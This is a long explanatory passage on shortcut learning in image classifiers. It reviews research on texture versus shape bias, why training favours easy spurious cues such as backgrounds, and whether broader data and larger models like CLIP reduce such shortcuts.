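Many researchers believed that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. Among other evidence, networks that could use only small patches of a picture still did surprisingly well on ImageNet, which suggested that texture mattered more. Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which have a shape but almost no texture, and the networks did much worse than people. But the training data had not included such pictures, which could explain the result by itself. The researchers needed more natural-looking pictures in which the shape and texture matched different objects.

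They made the pictures with style transfer, which redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. For a man-made object, it was often many copies of the object side by side. The four networks in the study had classified all the source pictures correctly. Combining them gave 1,280 new pictures, including a cat with elephant skin. In 80 of these, shape and texture came from the same category, so they left those out of the analysis.

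Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had a second and a half to click one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them to choose the category they saw and said there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers converted the networks' answers from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the 16 categories.

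The score is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet, the oldest of the networks, scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

To test whether this came from the networks' design or their training data, the team repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that an object's surface carried almost no information about its class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. The team also trained networks limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Such a network had the right class among its top five answers 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10% of the time on repainted ones. Local patterns were therefore enough to score well on ImageNet, and repainting made them much less useful.

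*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* concludes that the preference for texture came from the data, not from the networks' design. It suggests that texture was a sufficient shortcut for classifying the images, so nothing in training made the networks learn much else.

Texture is an unusual shortcut because animals rarely have the skin texture of another species, and it is sometimes a better cue than shape. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with one modified to favour shape. The modified network did slightly better on sketches (57.6% correct against 54.5%) but far worse at telling dog breeds apart (45.0% against 71.5%).

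### Problems with the conflict pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to how the experiment compared people with networks. First, style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, while the object's shape filled only part of it. This gave texture an advantage, because convolutional networks add up evidence from all over an image. Second, the textures also contained colour and bits of shape, so a network that classifies a texture made of bottles as "bottle" may be recognising the outlines of small bottles. Third, the icons that people clicked on showed object silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

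Geirhos and his co-authors appear not to have answered these objections in print, but their original paper has two relevant control experiments. In one, they filled an object's silhouette with texture and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these pictures, as Burgert and colleagues would expect, but people still preferred shape. In the other, they told ten new participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture's category, yet these people still often chose the shape. Uncertainty about which cue to use cannot explain those choices, so the icons are unlikely to account for the whole human result.

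People may also have chosen shape because they could not make out the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in pictures from the original test. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Style transfer gives no control over how strong each cue is, and in some pictures one hides the other. An elephant's texture, for instance, makes a keyboard unrecognisable.

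Kim and colleagues also object to the score, which leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A model that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% therefore scores the same as one with 80% and 20%, though the second is far better at using both. This matters because networks often match neither cue in the conflict pictures. Across the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks they tested, the top answer out of all 1,000 classes matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Even when the team restricted the networks to the test's own categories, the figures were only 20% and 30%, so about half the answers matched neither.

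### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argued that a network might classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, even if the network can classify ordinary photographs without it. They proposed weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy the model keeps.

They took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the object's overall shape. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. Twenty people took part, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table gives the accuracy of people and some of the models on the altered photographs, as a share of their accuracy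 on the unaltered ones.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy when texture was reduced as when overall shape was disrupted, and far more when local shape was disrupted. Small shuffled squares keep their texture and colour, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have stayed accurate on them, but the ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy. People kept 76%, so they apparently made better use of the remaining texture and colour in these pictures than the network did.

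The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the rise from 28% to 62% came from training. The modern version was trained for longer, with more varied distortions of its training pictures and stronger measures against memorising them. This did not work for every network. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two convolutional networks designed to use little computation, kept only 24% and 22% without local shape.

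These figures have limitations. The filter left about half of the fine detail in place by the researchers' own measures, so a network with no texture to use might keep much less than 80%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. The sample of twenty people is small, but the gap between 76% and 28% is too wide for that to matter much.

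Kim and colleagues think this method still does not deal properly with fine texture, so they built their own test, with ten categories that people recognise best by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise best by texture, such as strawberry. They made each cue as pure as they could and recorded how high the right class came in the model's full ranking. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, or almost no preference either way, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. Anilkumar Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, still treats texture bias as a flaw to correct, but starts from a ResNet-50 whose texture preference is only 55%. The size of the preference depends on the test, so none of these numbers is a fixed property of the network's design.

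Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, disputes that the texture hypothesis has failed. He criticises both the conflict pictures and the suppression method because neither separates the cues completely. He trained small networks on striped squares and dotted circles, so that either shape or texture was enough to get every answer right. When he swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed the texture. He attributes this to the design of convolutional networks, which process small regions first and discard much of the information about where things are.

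Kayyam's result is good evidence that networks can rely more on texture than on shape when both cues work equally well, at least with simple figures 28 pixels wide. It is weaker evidence that architecture is the cause, because a fully connected network, which has no built-in bias towards small regions, also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Other teams also changed ResNet-50's behaviour greatly by changing only its training, which counts against a purely architectural explanation. Kayyam replies that such training changes the behaviour but not the underlying mechanism.

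### Larger and newer models

On the original conflict pictures, large models have closed much of the gap with people in how often they choose shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that its largest model made 87% of its decisions by shape, a record at the time. The model is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others, so it can combine distant parts of an object early in processing. It has 22 billion adjustable numbers, roughly a thousand times as many as ResNet-50, and was trained on about four billion images.

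*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Geirhos was a co-author, and the work predates the critiques. When the models had to choose a category, they went by shape in 53 to 74% of the answers that counted. A version of CLIP that many of them use to process pictures scored about 60%. According to the paper, the only models known to reach the human level were classifiers built from image generators.

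By rewording the prompt, the researchers could also move one model's share of shape decisions down to 49% or up to 72%, with little change in accuracy. The image-processing part of such a model passes on both shape and texture cues, and the language part tends to suppress one of them. Like BERT with subjects and objects, these models did not always use the information they had, but here a sentence of instruction could partly change which cue they used.

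All these scores have the weaknesses of the original test, so a rise may only mean that a model has become worse at recognising texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoided this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces form a wolf in one arrangement, for example, and an elephant in another, so only the arrangement distinguishes the animals. A model scores a point only if it recognises both pictures, which guessing would achieve less than 2% of the time.

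ResNet-50 scored 17%. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on captioned pictures, scored 78%. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76% and 75%. The best of the 86 models scored close to people. Networks limited to small patches scored 6% or less, so a model cannot do well just by examining the joins between pieces.

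Doshi and colleagues also tested networks trained on repainted pictures. These networks preferred shape much more than ordinary networks did on the old test, but scored hardly any better on the anagrams. The network whose shape preference rose from 22% to 81% may therefore have learned to disregard texture without learning much more about overall shape.

The 2026 measurements also show that the kind of training matters. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines 25 models, including recent ones such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal signals to tell which patches of a photograph belonged to the main object. When they replaced all the textures at random, the classifier worked as well as before for several models. Larger models generally did better, and models trained to name objects tended to do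 worse. The result shows that the models represent shape, but they may not use it to recognise objects, since separating an object from its background is a different task.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) still finds a preference for texture in standard vision models on a new set of pictures whose shape and texture conflict. Language guidance during training shifted the models towards shape. None of these newer tests covers the leading AI assistants of late 2026.

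### What remains of the difference

The contrast between 96% and 22% points to a real difference between networks and people, but it doesn't reliably measure how far apart their concepts are, and "texture" at best partly describes the difference. Older networks depended heavily on small local patterns, including pieces of contour. They did badly when those pieces were broken up, and also when the right answer depended only on how the pieces were arranged. People cope with both, and some newer models come close to people on each of these tests. The reasons are part of the wider question of how broader data and larger models affect shortcuts.

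This gives the selection claim some support, because ordinary training on labelled photographs did produce rules that people would not use, and accuracy scores did not reveal them. The two transformers with nearly equal ImageNet scores and very different anagram scores show this more clearly than the cat with elephant skin. The dispute also points to a difficulty that Yudkowsky's argument does not mention. Researchers could run any test they liked on these networks, and they still disagreed for years about which concept the networks had learned.

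The conflict pictures resemble his unlabelled items in that ImageNet's labels do not determine whether a cat with elephant skin is a cat, so the experimenters had to ask people what they saw. But a stronger preference for shape would not solve the problem of his smiley faces. A smiley face has the curve of a smile but no skin texture, so a network that relied on the texture of real faces might reject it, while one that relied on shape could well accept it.

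## Why does training settle on a shortcut?

Training reduces the loss, which is the average penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers across all training examples. Any cue that predicts the label can lower this average, whether or not the trainers meant the classifier to use it.

An average can also hide failure in a small group. Classifiers trained on Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying shortcuts, must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In the test photographs, each kind of bird appears equally often against both. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, took a ResNet-18 (a smaller version of ResNet-50) pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds. It classified about 82% of the test photographs correctly, but only 47% of the waterbirds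 on land, compared with 93% of those on water.

That 47% is the network's worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the test data into groups, here by bird and background, and take the accuracy of the group where the network does worst. This can be low even when average accuracy is high. The same team trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The network was right about 95% of the time overall but recognised only 40% of blond men, because most of the blond people in the data were women.

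### Two cues and one average

A sensible procedure can produce this result, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half the birds are waterbirds and that the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs. The network classifies the bird's shape correctly 90% of the time, and errors in the two cues are independent. Out of 1,000 photographs, both cues are then right in 855, only the background is right in 95, only the shape is right in 45, and neither is right in 5.

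The choice of cue matters only in the 140 photographs where the cues disagree, and the background is right in 95 of those. The most accurate rule overall is therefore to follow the background every time. This rule scores 95% on average but 0% on the 50 photographs where the background misleads. A rule that followed shape would score 90% in every group, but it would count as worse in training because its average would be lower.

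Log-odds give a general way to do this calculation. A cue that is right with probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)). When independent cues agree, their log-odds add, and when two disagree, the best rule follows the cue with the larger log-odds. Here that cue is the background, which has log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, while shape has ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. If the network improves at reading shape until that cue is right 97% of the time, the log-odds of shape rise to 3.48 and the best rule follows shape instead.

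| Background matches | Network reads shape correctly | Best rule | Average accuracy | Accuracy where the background misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | follow the background | 95% | 0% |
| 95% | 97% | follow the shape | 97% | 97% |
| 100% | anything below 100% | follow the background | 100% | 0%, but the data contain no such photographs |

When the background matches the label in every training photograph, a network that uses only the background can't improve its score by learning to read shape. Even a network that read shape perfectly would only score the same.

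When background predicts the label correctly in 95% of photographs and the network's reading of shape does so in 90%, the labels are not really ambiguous, since 50 in every 1,000 contradict the background rule. Training still selects the shortcut because the network is bad at recognizing shape. A more capable network could avoid it when trained on the same photographs, so Yudkowsky's remark that a neural network the size of a planet would fail in the same way does not hold here. Ordinary test data could also expose the shortcut if somebody grouped the photographs by background.

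If a network can read shape correctly 97% of the time, it gets the lowest average error by relying on shape, the intended feature. If it still relies on the background, some other bias in how it learns must be the cause. When the background always matches the label, the data fit both rules equally well. Inductive bias then determines which rule the network learns, and test data from the same source can't show which one it learned. Yudkowsky's two small datasets are an example, because nothing in them distinguishes a human smile from a molecular smiley face.

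In real photographs, some birds are easy to recognise and others are blurred or half hidden, so a good rule might rely on shape in clear pictures and on background in unclear ones. This may be why most of the networks in the background-swapping experiments lost only part of their accuracy. The background also remains useful after shape becomes the more accurate cue. When a network reads shape correctly in 97% of photographs, shape is right in only 63% of the photographs where the cues disagree, and the network can lower its loss by being less confident about those.

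### Easier cues can beat better ones

The bird example assumes that a network weighs each cue by how well it predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks may not do this. They built datasets that let them control how simple each cue was. In one dataset, every example was a list of 50 numbers, and any one of those numbers was enough to determine the label. For one number, a single threshold separated the two classes. Each of the other 49 required four thresholds, because the classes alternated across five bands of values.

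The networks used only the number with the single threshold. Performance fell to chance when the researchers shuffled that number among the test examples, but did not change when they shuffled all 49 others. Networks trained without the simple number learned the banded numbers perfectly, so the banded numbers were not too hard to learn. This tendency of training to find simple rules is called simplicity bias.

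Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to go by.

In these tests every cue predicted the label perfectly, so the labels gave no reason to prefer one cue over another. The researchers then made the simple number less reliable, so that it was right at most 95% of the time, while each banded number was still always right. Using the more complex banded numbers would now give a lower average error than using the simple number. The networks still relied on the simple number and were right on about 95% of new examples. They were right on 98 to nearly 100% of their training examples, which suggests that they memorised the exceptions instead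 of learning the bands. A search over many training settings did not help.

Such total reliance on one cue is more extreme than anything seen in the experiments with real photographs. Alternating bands are also an odd feature, and the networks in the last test were small. Still, the results show that a network can settle on a shortcut even when it could learn a better rule that would lower its error.

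In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two cues and made one of them more available by multiplying its size in the input. Because the cues were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent, so the researchers measured how far each network's reliance exceeded the ideal.

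The networks relied too much on the more available feature, sometimes even when it was less predictive. In one test, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. The bias was larger in networks with more layers and small in linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between their layers.

In pictures, size can make a cue more available. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape indicating the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the animal does, which may help explain why networks use it so much. The team tested this on the Waterbirds dataset by enlarging the birds, deleting patches of the background or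 removing its colour. Each change improved accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. The researchers changed the pictures directly, which gives better evidence than a correlation between background size and errors would.

### Which cue training learns first

Lim and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why some cues are so easy to learn. It begins with a table that has a row and a column for every training example. Each entry shows how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output on another. This table is the neural tangent kernel, the "NTK" in the paper's title.

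Mathematicians can break such a table down into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. A pattern assigns an output to every example. One pattern might be positive for photographs with water and negative for photographs with land. In an extremely wide network the table hardly changes during training, and under a standard loss the error in each pattern shrinks separately:

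error left in pattern *i* after time *t* = e^(−ηλᵢt) × error at the start

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The larger the eigenvalue, the faster the network learns the pattern. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, by the time training has removed 99% of the error in the first, 63% of the error in the second remains.

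Lim and colleagues show that, in linear networks, patterns shared by large clusters of examples have large eigenvalues. A training step on one picture of a waterbird in front of a lake also changes the output for every similar picture, so thousands of these examples push the network in the same direction. The few pictures of waterbirds on land give a much weaker push. The shortcut is therefore one of the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues.

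The paper also shows that slower patterns don't always catch up with a cue learned first. In a linear network, the cue from the larger clusters still has more influence after training has finished, as long as the examples within each cluster vary. This remained true when training penalised large outputs. An earlier explanation attributed shortcuts mainly to training's tendency to put the boundary between classes as far as possible from the examples. The penalty counteracts that tendency, so the tendency cannot be the only cause.

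This seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that their linear networks had almost no bias. Much of the disagreement is probably because the two teams measured different things. Hermann and colleagues asked whether a network used the shortcut more than the best classifier would. Lim and colleagues found that the best linear solution itself gives more weight to the cue that most examples share, much as the best rule in the bird example relies on the background.

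The mathematics is exact only for linear networks and simplified data, and the account of learning speed also assumes an infinitely wide network. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result for a small nonlinear network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard training method, which adjusts the network slightly after each batch of examples. In the paper's data, the label depends on whether two numbers differ, so neither number predicts it alone. A third number matches the label in nearly every example.

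The network learns the third number first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples confidently, those examples produce only small corrections, so the network learns the true rule more slowly. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third number matches the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the true rule if the third number were absent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) has a similar theorem, which shows that early in training the network learns the spurious cue faster than the intended feature if the cue's strength, after a reduction for its imperfect correlation with the label, still exceeds the feature's strength.

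LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires the share of misleading examples to shrink towards zero, a setting close to the case where the background always matches. They also have preliminary evidence that when the share stays fixed, the network learns the true rule if training goes on long enough, though it does not forget the shortcut.

The network's initial weights also affect which patterns have large eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues tested this by training two ResNet-18s to tell dogs from cats, one starting from random weights and the other pretrained on ImageNet. In the training photographs, 95% of the cats were dark, compared with 5% of the dogs. They then tested both networks on photographs in which colour was unrelated to the animal.

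The network that started from random weights relied on colour. Its answers were closer to a rule that counted only dark cats as cats, and every other animal as a dog, than to the true labels. The pretrained network relied mainly on the animal itself, and throughout its training the true labels lined up better with the top eigenfunctions than the colour-based rule did. Both networks had the same design and were trained on the same dog and cat photographs, so the difference came from what the pretrained one had already learned.

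However, ImageNet contains many labelled dogs and cats, so pretraining had already trained the network on almost exactly this task. ImageNet pretraining helped much less with the ResNet-18 that missed more than half of the waterbirds on land. Pretraining can make an intended feature easier to learn, but the small test on dogs and cats does not show how often it does.

### The same score from different rules

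Chance also affects which rule a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. To look for such models, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the same training many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the network's starting values.

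Fifty copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in this way all scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. Much larger networks, pretrained on a huge collection of images, also varied far more on some kinds of altered pictures than on ordinary ones.

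The team's experiment with BERT shows which cue a network uses, which the pixelated pictures do not. The team trained 100 versions of the language model, made with different random seeds, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The team then tested them on sentences that mentioned a person by profession, another person, and "he" or "she". The wording always settled which person the pronoun referred to, so its gender should have made no difference.

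Gender did affect the answers. How much it changed a version's answers for each profession correlated with the actual share of women in that profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across versions, so versions with almost identical scores relied on the stereotype to quite different degrees.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where several rules score equally well, from a conflict between the average score and the behaviour people want. The bird example with 90% shape reading is a conflict, because following the background produces the higher score. Every network that reaches the best score in that example should have the same fault. With underspecification, retraining with new seeds may produce networks with different faults. Developers can therefore learn something about the cause of a failure by training the same model several times.

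Training runs can vary in this way and still have a simplicity bias if chance matters mainly when several rules are about equally easy to learn. When one cue is much easier than the rest, every run is likely to find it, which could explain why network after network learned the same cue in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. They also combined the answers of several separately trained networks, and the combination still ignored all the complex cues because each network did.

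For the selection claim, underspecification means that even a fixed dataset and design do not determine which concept a network learns. This also gives some reason for optimism, because if models with equal scores rely on a stereotype to different degrees, developers may be able to choose or train one that relies on it less without losing ordinary accuracy.

### Would any learner do this?

Some of these problems also arise outside neural networks. Any method that minimises average error will rely on the background when the background is the better predictor. Underspecification is also general, and D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard epidemic model that has only two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D.

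If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is also 0.2. Early case counts cannot distinguish the two epidemics, although each infected person initially infects an average of three others in the first and 1.4 in the second. Such fits can match the early data equally well and still predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. More computing power would not help a forecaster who had only the early counts.

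It is less obvious that every learner would prefer simple cues. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found a form of this preference in common network designs independently of gradient descent, the family of training methods that includes SGD. Gradient descent therefore cannot be the whole cause, though many explanations attribute the preference to it.

Designers can change how strong the simplicity bias is. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the bias depends partly on the activation function, the small nonlinear step inside each unit, and searches for functions that suit particular tasks better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) instead keeps training away from the directions that normally dominate it, which led networks to learn complex features in a difficult test. Its authors know of no generic solution to simplicity bias.

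Removing the bias would not solve the problem either. Many researchers think it is why large networks can learn general rules instead of memorising their examples. A learner also needs some preference among possible concepts, as Yudkowsky showed by counting them.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, asked what an ideal learner would do if its goal were to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total includes the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. Describing a given rule takes a fixed number of bits, but correcting its errors takes more as the number of examples grows. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, but its errors take a tenth of a bit less per photograph to correct. The ideal learner would then use the shortcut until it had 10,000 photographs,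 and the intended rule after that.

Networks behaved in much the same way when trained to tell small digits from large ones in pictures where the digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable cue than its shape. With few examples they relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. Across many versions of the test, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

More data did not always help, however. In some versions, the pictures also had watermarks, which were hard to learn but predicted the label better than the digit did. The watermarks depended on each picture's source, so they could mislead the networks on pictures from a new source. With enough data, the networks switched from using the digit to using the watermark.

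These results suggest that using a shortcut can be reasonable when data are scarce, but they are weaker evidence that every learner would choose the same one. Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's complexity from how quickly neural networks learned it, so the rules that are simple for their ideal learner are the ones the networks learned quickly. Other teams measure simplicity by the number of thresholds a rule needs, or by eigenvalues. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that there is no agreed definition of a shortcut either.

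The compression argument is most troubling when two rules give the same answer on every training example. The more complex rule then doesn't shorten the description of any example, so an ideal learner would choose the simpler one however much data it had. Yudkowsky's datasets are like this. For a learner that starts from pixels, "a curved mouth" may well be simpler than the intended rule, which needs an extra condition to exclude molecular smiley faces.

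But how much extra information a learner needs to encode a rule depends on what it has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because a network that has absorbed structure from varied data needs fewer extra bits to encode a complex rule. If a learner already has a category for people smiling, the intended rule may take fewer extra bits than the shortcut.

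## Do broader data and larger models remove shortcuts?

Most of the networks that relied on copyright tags, hospital markings or backgrounds were small, and many were trained on narrow collections, so shortcuts might fade as data broadens and models grow. The account of why training settles on shortcuts gives this some support. A network that detects shape more accurately gains more by using it, and varied photographs contain more exceptions to any misleading cue. But developers usually enlarge the data and the model together, so a newer model's success does not show which change was responsible. "Broader data" is also ambiguous, because it can mean more pictures, pictures from more sources, or more carefully selected pictures.

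### CLIP and the case for broad data

The best-known evidence for broad data comes from CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learned from about 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. It was trained to pick which of 32,768 text snippets belonged to a given picture. To use CLIP as a classifier, people write a description of each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the one that best fits the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model gets no training on the task itself.

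CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 had learned from. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose much of their accuracy on harder or altered versions of the test, and OpenAI reported that CLIP narrowed this gap by up to 75%. It compared ordinary classifiers to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. To test this explanation, it fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal signals using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven datasets that measure robustness did not improve, so what the extra training taught was useful only on ImageNet.

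In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that CLIP scored 88% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI concluded that CLIP still generalised poorly to pictures that its training data did not cover. Broad training may have helped mainly by covering more kinds of picture.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five differences between CLIP and earlier classifiers that might explain CLIP's robustness: the number of pictures, the mix of pictures, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the task of matching pictures to text. The mix of pictures mattered most. Training a network to match ImageNet's pictures to captions did not make it robust, but training an ordinary classifier on a more varied set of 15 million pictures did.

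CLIP's success does not seem to depend much on its huge training set containing near-copies of the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training pictures that most resembled those in the tests. Accuracy fell most on sketches, by about 11% of its previous level.

CLIP still used backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88% of the waterbirds on water in the Waterbirds dataset and 70% of those on land. A ResNet-18 tested by Lim and colleagues recognised only 47% of those on land, but that network was trained on the dataset's skewed photographs, while CLIP was not. A modified version of CLIP trained on only 12 million pictures was less sensitive to the background than the original, so a larger training set was not the only way to reduce the problem.

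### A test built around CLIP's own mistakes

The altered versions of ImageNet were designed for ImageNet classifiers, so a model with different training data could do well on them and still rely on other cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test around CLIP. They took wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they kept the background on which one CLIP model did best and the one on which it did worst.

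That model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% of those on grass. It recognised 88% of vultures against the sky and 42% of those in trees. Its average accuracy fell from 67% on the easy backgrounds to 37% on the hard ones. This drop exaggerates the model's general weakness, because the researchers used its failures to choose the photographs. They did not use the other CLIP models to choose them, so those models are better evidence. Their accuracy fell by between 9 and 24 percentage points.

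Networks trained on ImageNet generally did better on this test. ResNet-50 lost 15 points, and the best lost only 8. But the test was selected using CLIP's mistakes, which favours ImageNet networks, much as the earlier tests favoured CLIP. Together, the results suggest that broader data changed both which misleading cues a model learned and how strongly it relied on them. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds may not account for the whole loss. A vulture in a tree, for example, may also be smaller or half hidden.

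Wang and colleagues also separated the effects of data and model size. The table shows how many points of accuracy two sizes of CLIP model lost on the hard backgrounds.

| Training data | Smaller model (ViT-B/16) | Larger model (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pictures | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION, 2 billion pictures | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| DataComp, 1 billion filtered pictures | 16.1 | 9.4 |
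| DFN, 2 billion filtered pictures | 14.4 | 10.2 |

LAION is a loosely filtered collection of web pictures and captions. On this test, using five times as much of it reduced the loss by only two points or less, while switching to the more strictly filtered collections reduced it by four to seven points. Switching to the larger model also reduced it by four to seven points in most rows.

The researchers also proved, for a simplified model, that learning from captions gives no special protection against shortcuts. If captions that name an animal usually accompany pictures with a certain background, the model learns to match the background to the animal's name.

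Captions can introduce new kinds of error. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than simple classifiers did, and larger versions did better still. But CLIP did much worse when a picture contained misleading text, or when a category's name had two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine.

### A comparison of 194 models

The largest study of the question, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), tested 194 publicly available models zero-shot. The models match pictures to text, as CLIP does. They have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion pictures.

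The researchers ran three tests. They used ImageNet to measure general accuracy. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell whether a person had blond hair, with gender as the one misleading cue. On UrbanCars, the task was to tell whether a car was a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. UrbanCars has two misleading cues because its makers pasted each car onto a city or country background and added an object such as a traffic light or a cow. In one of the hardest groups, a country car stands on a city street beside a city object. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

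The table shows rank correlations. A value of 1 means that ranking the models by size, or by amount of data, gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, while 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated.

| | ImageNet | CelebA (one cue) | UrbanCars (two cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars. Three models that scored 83 to 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars.

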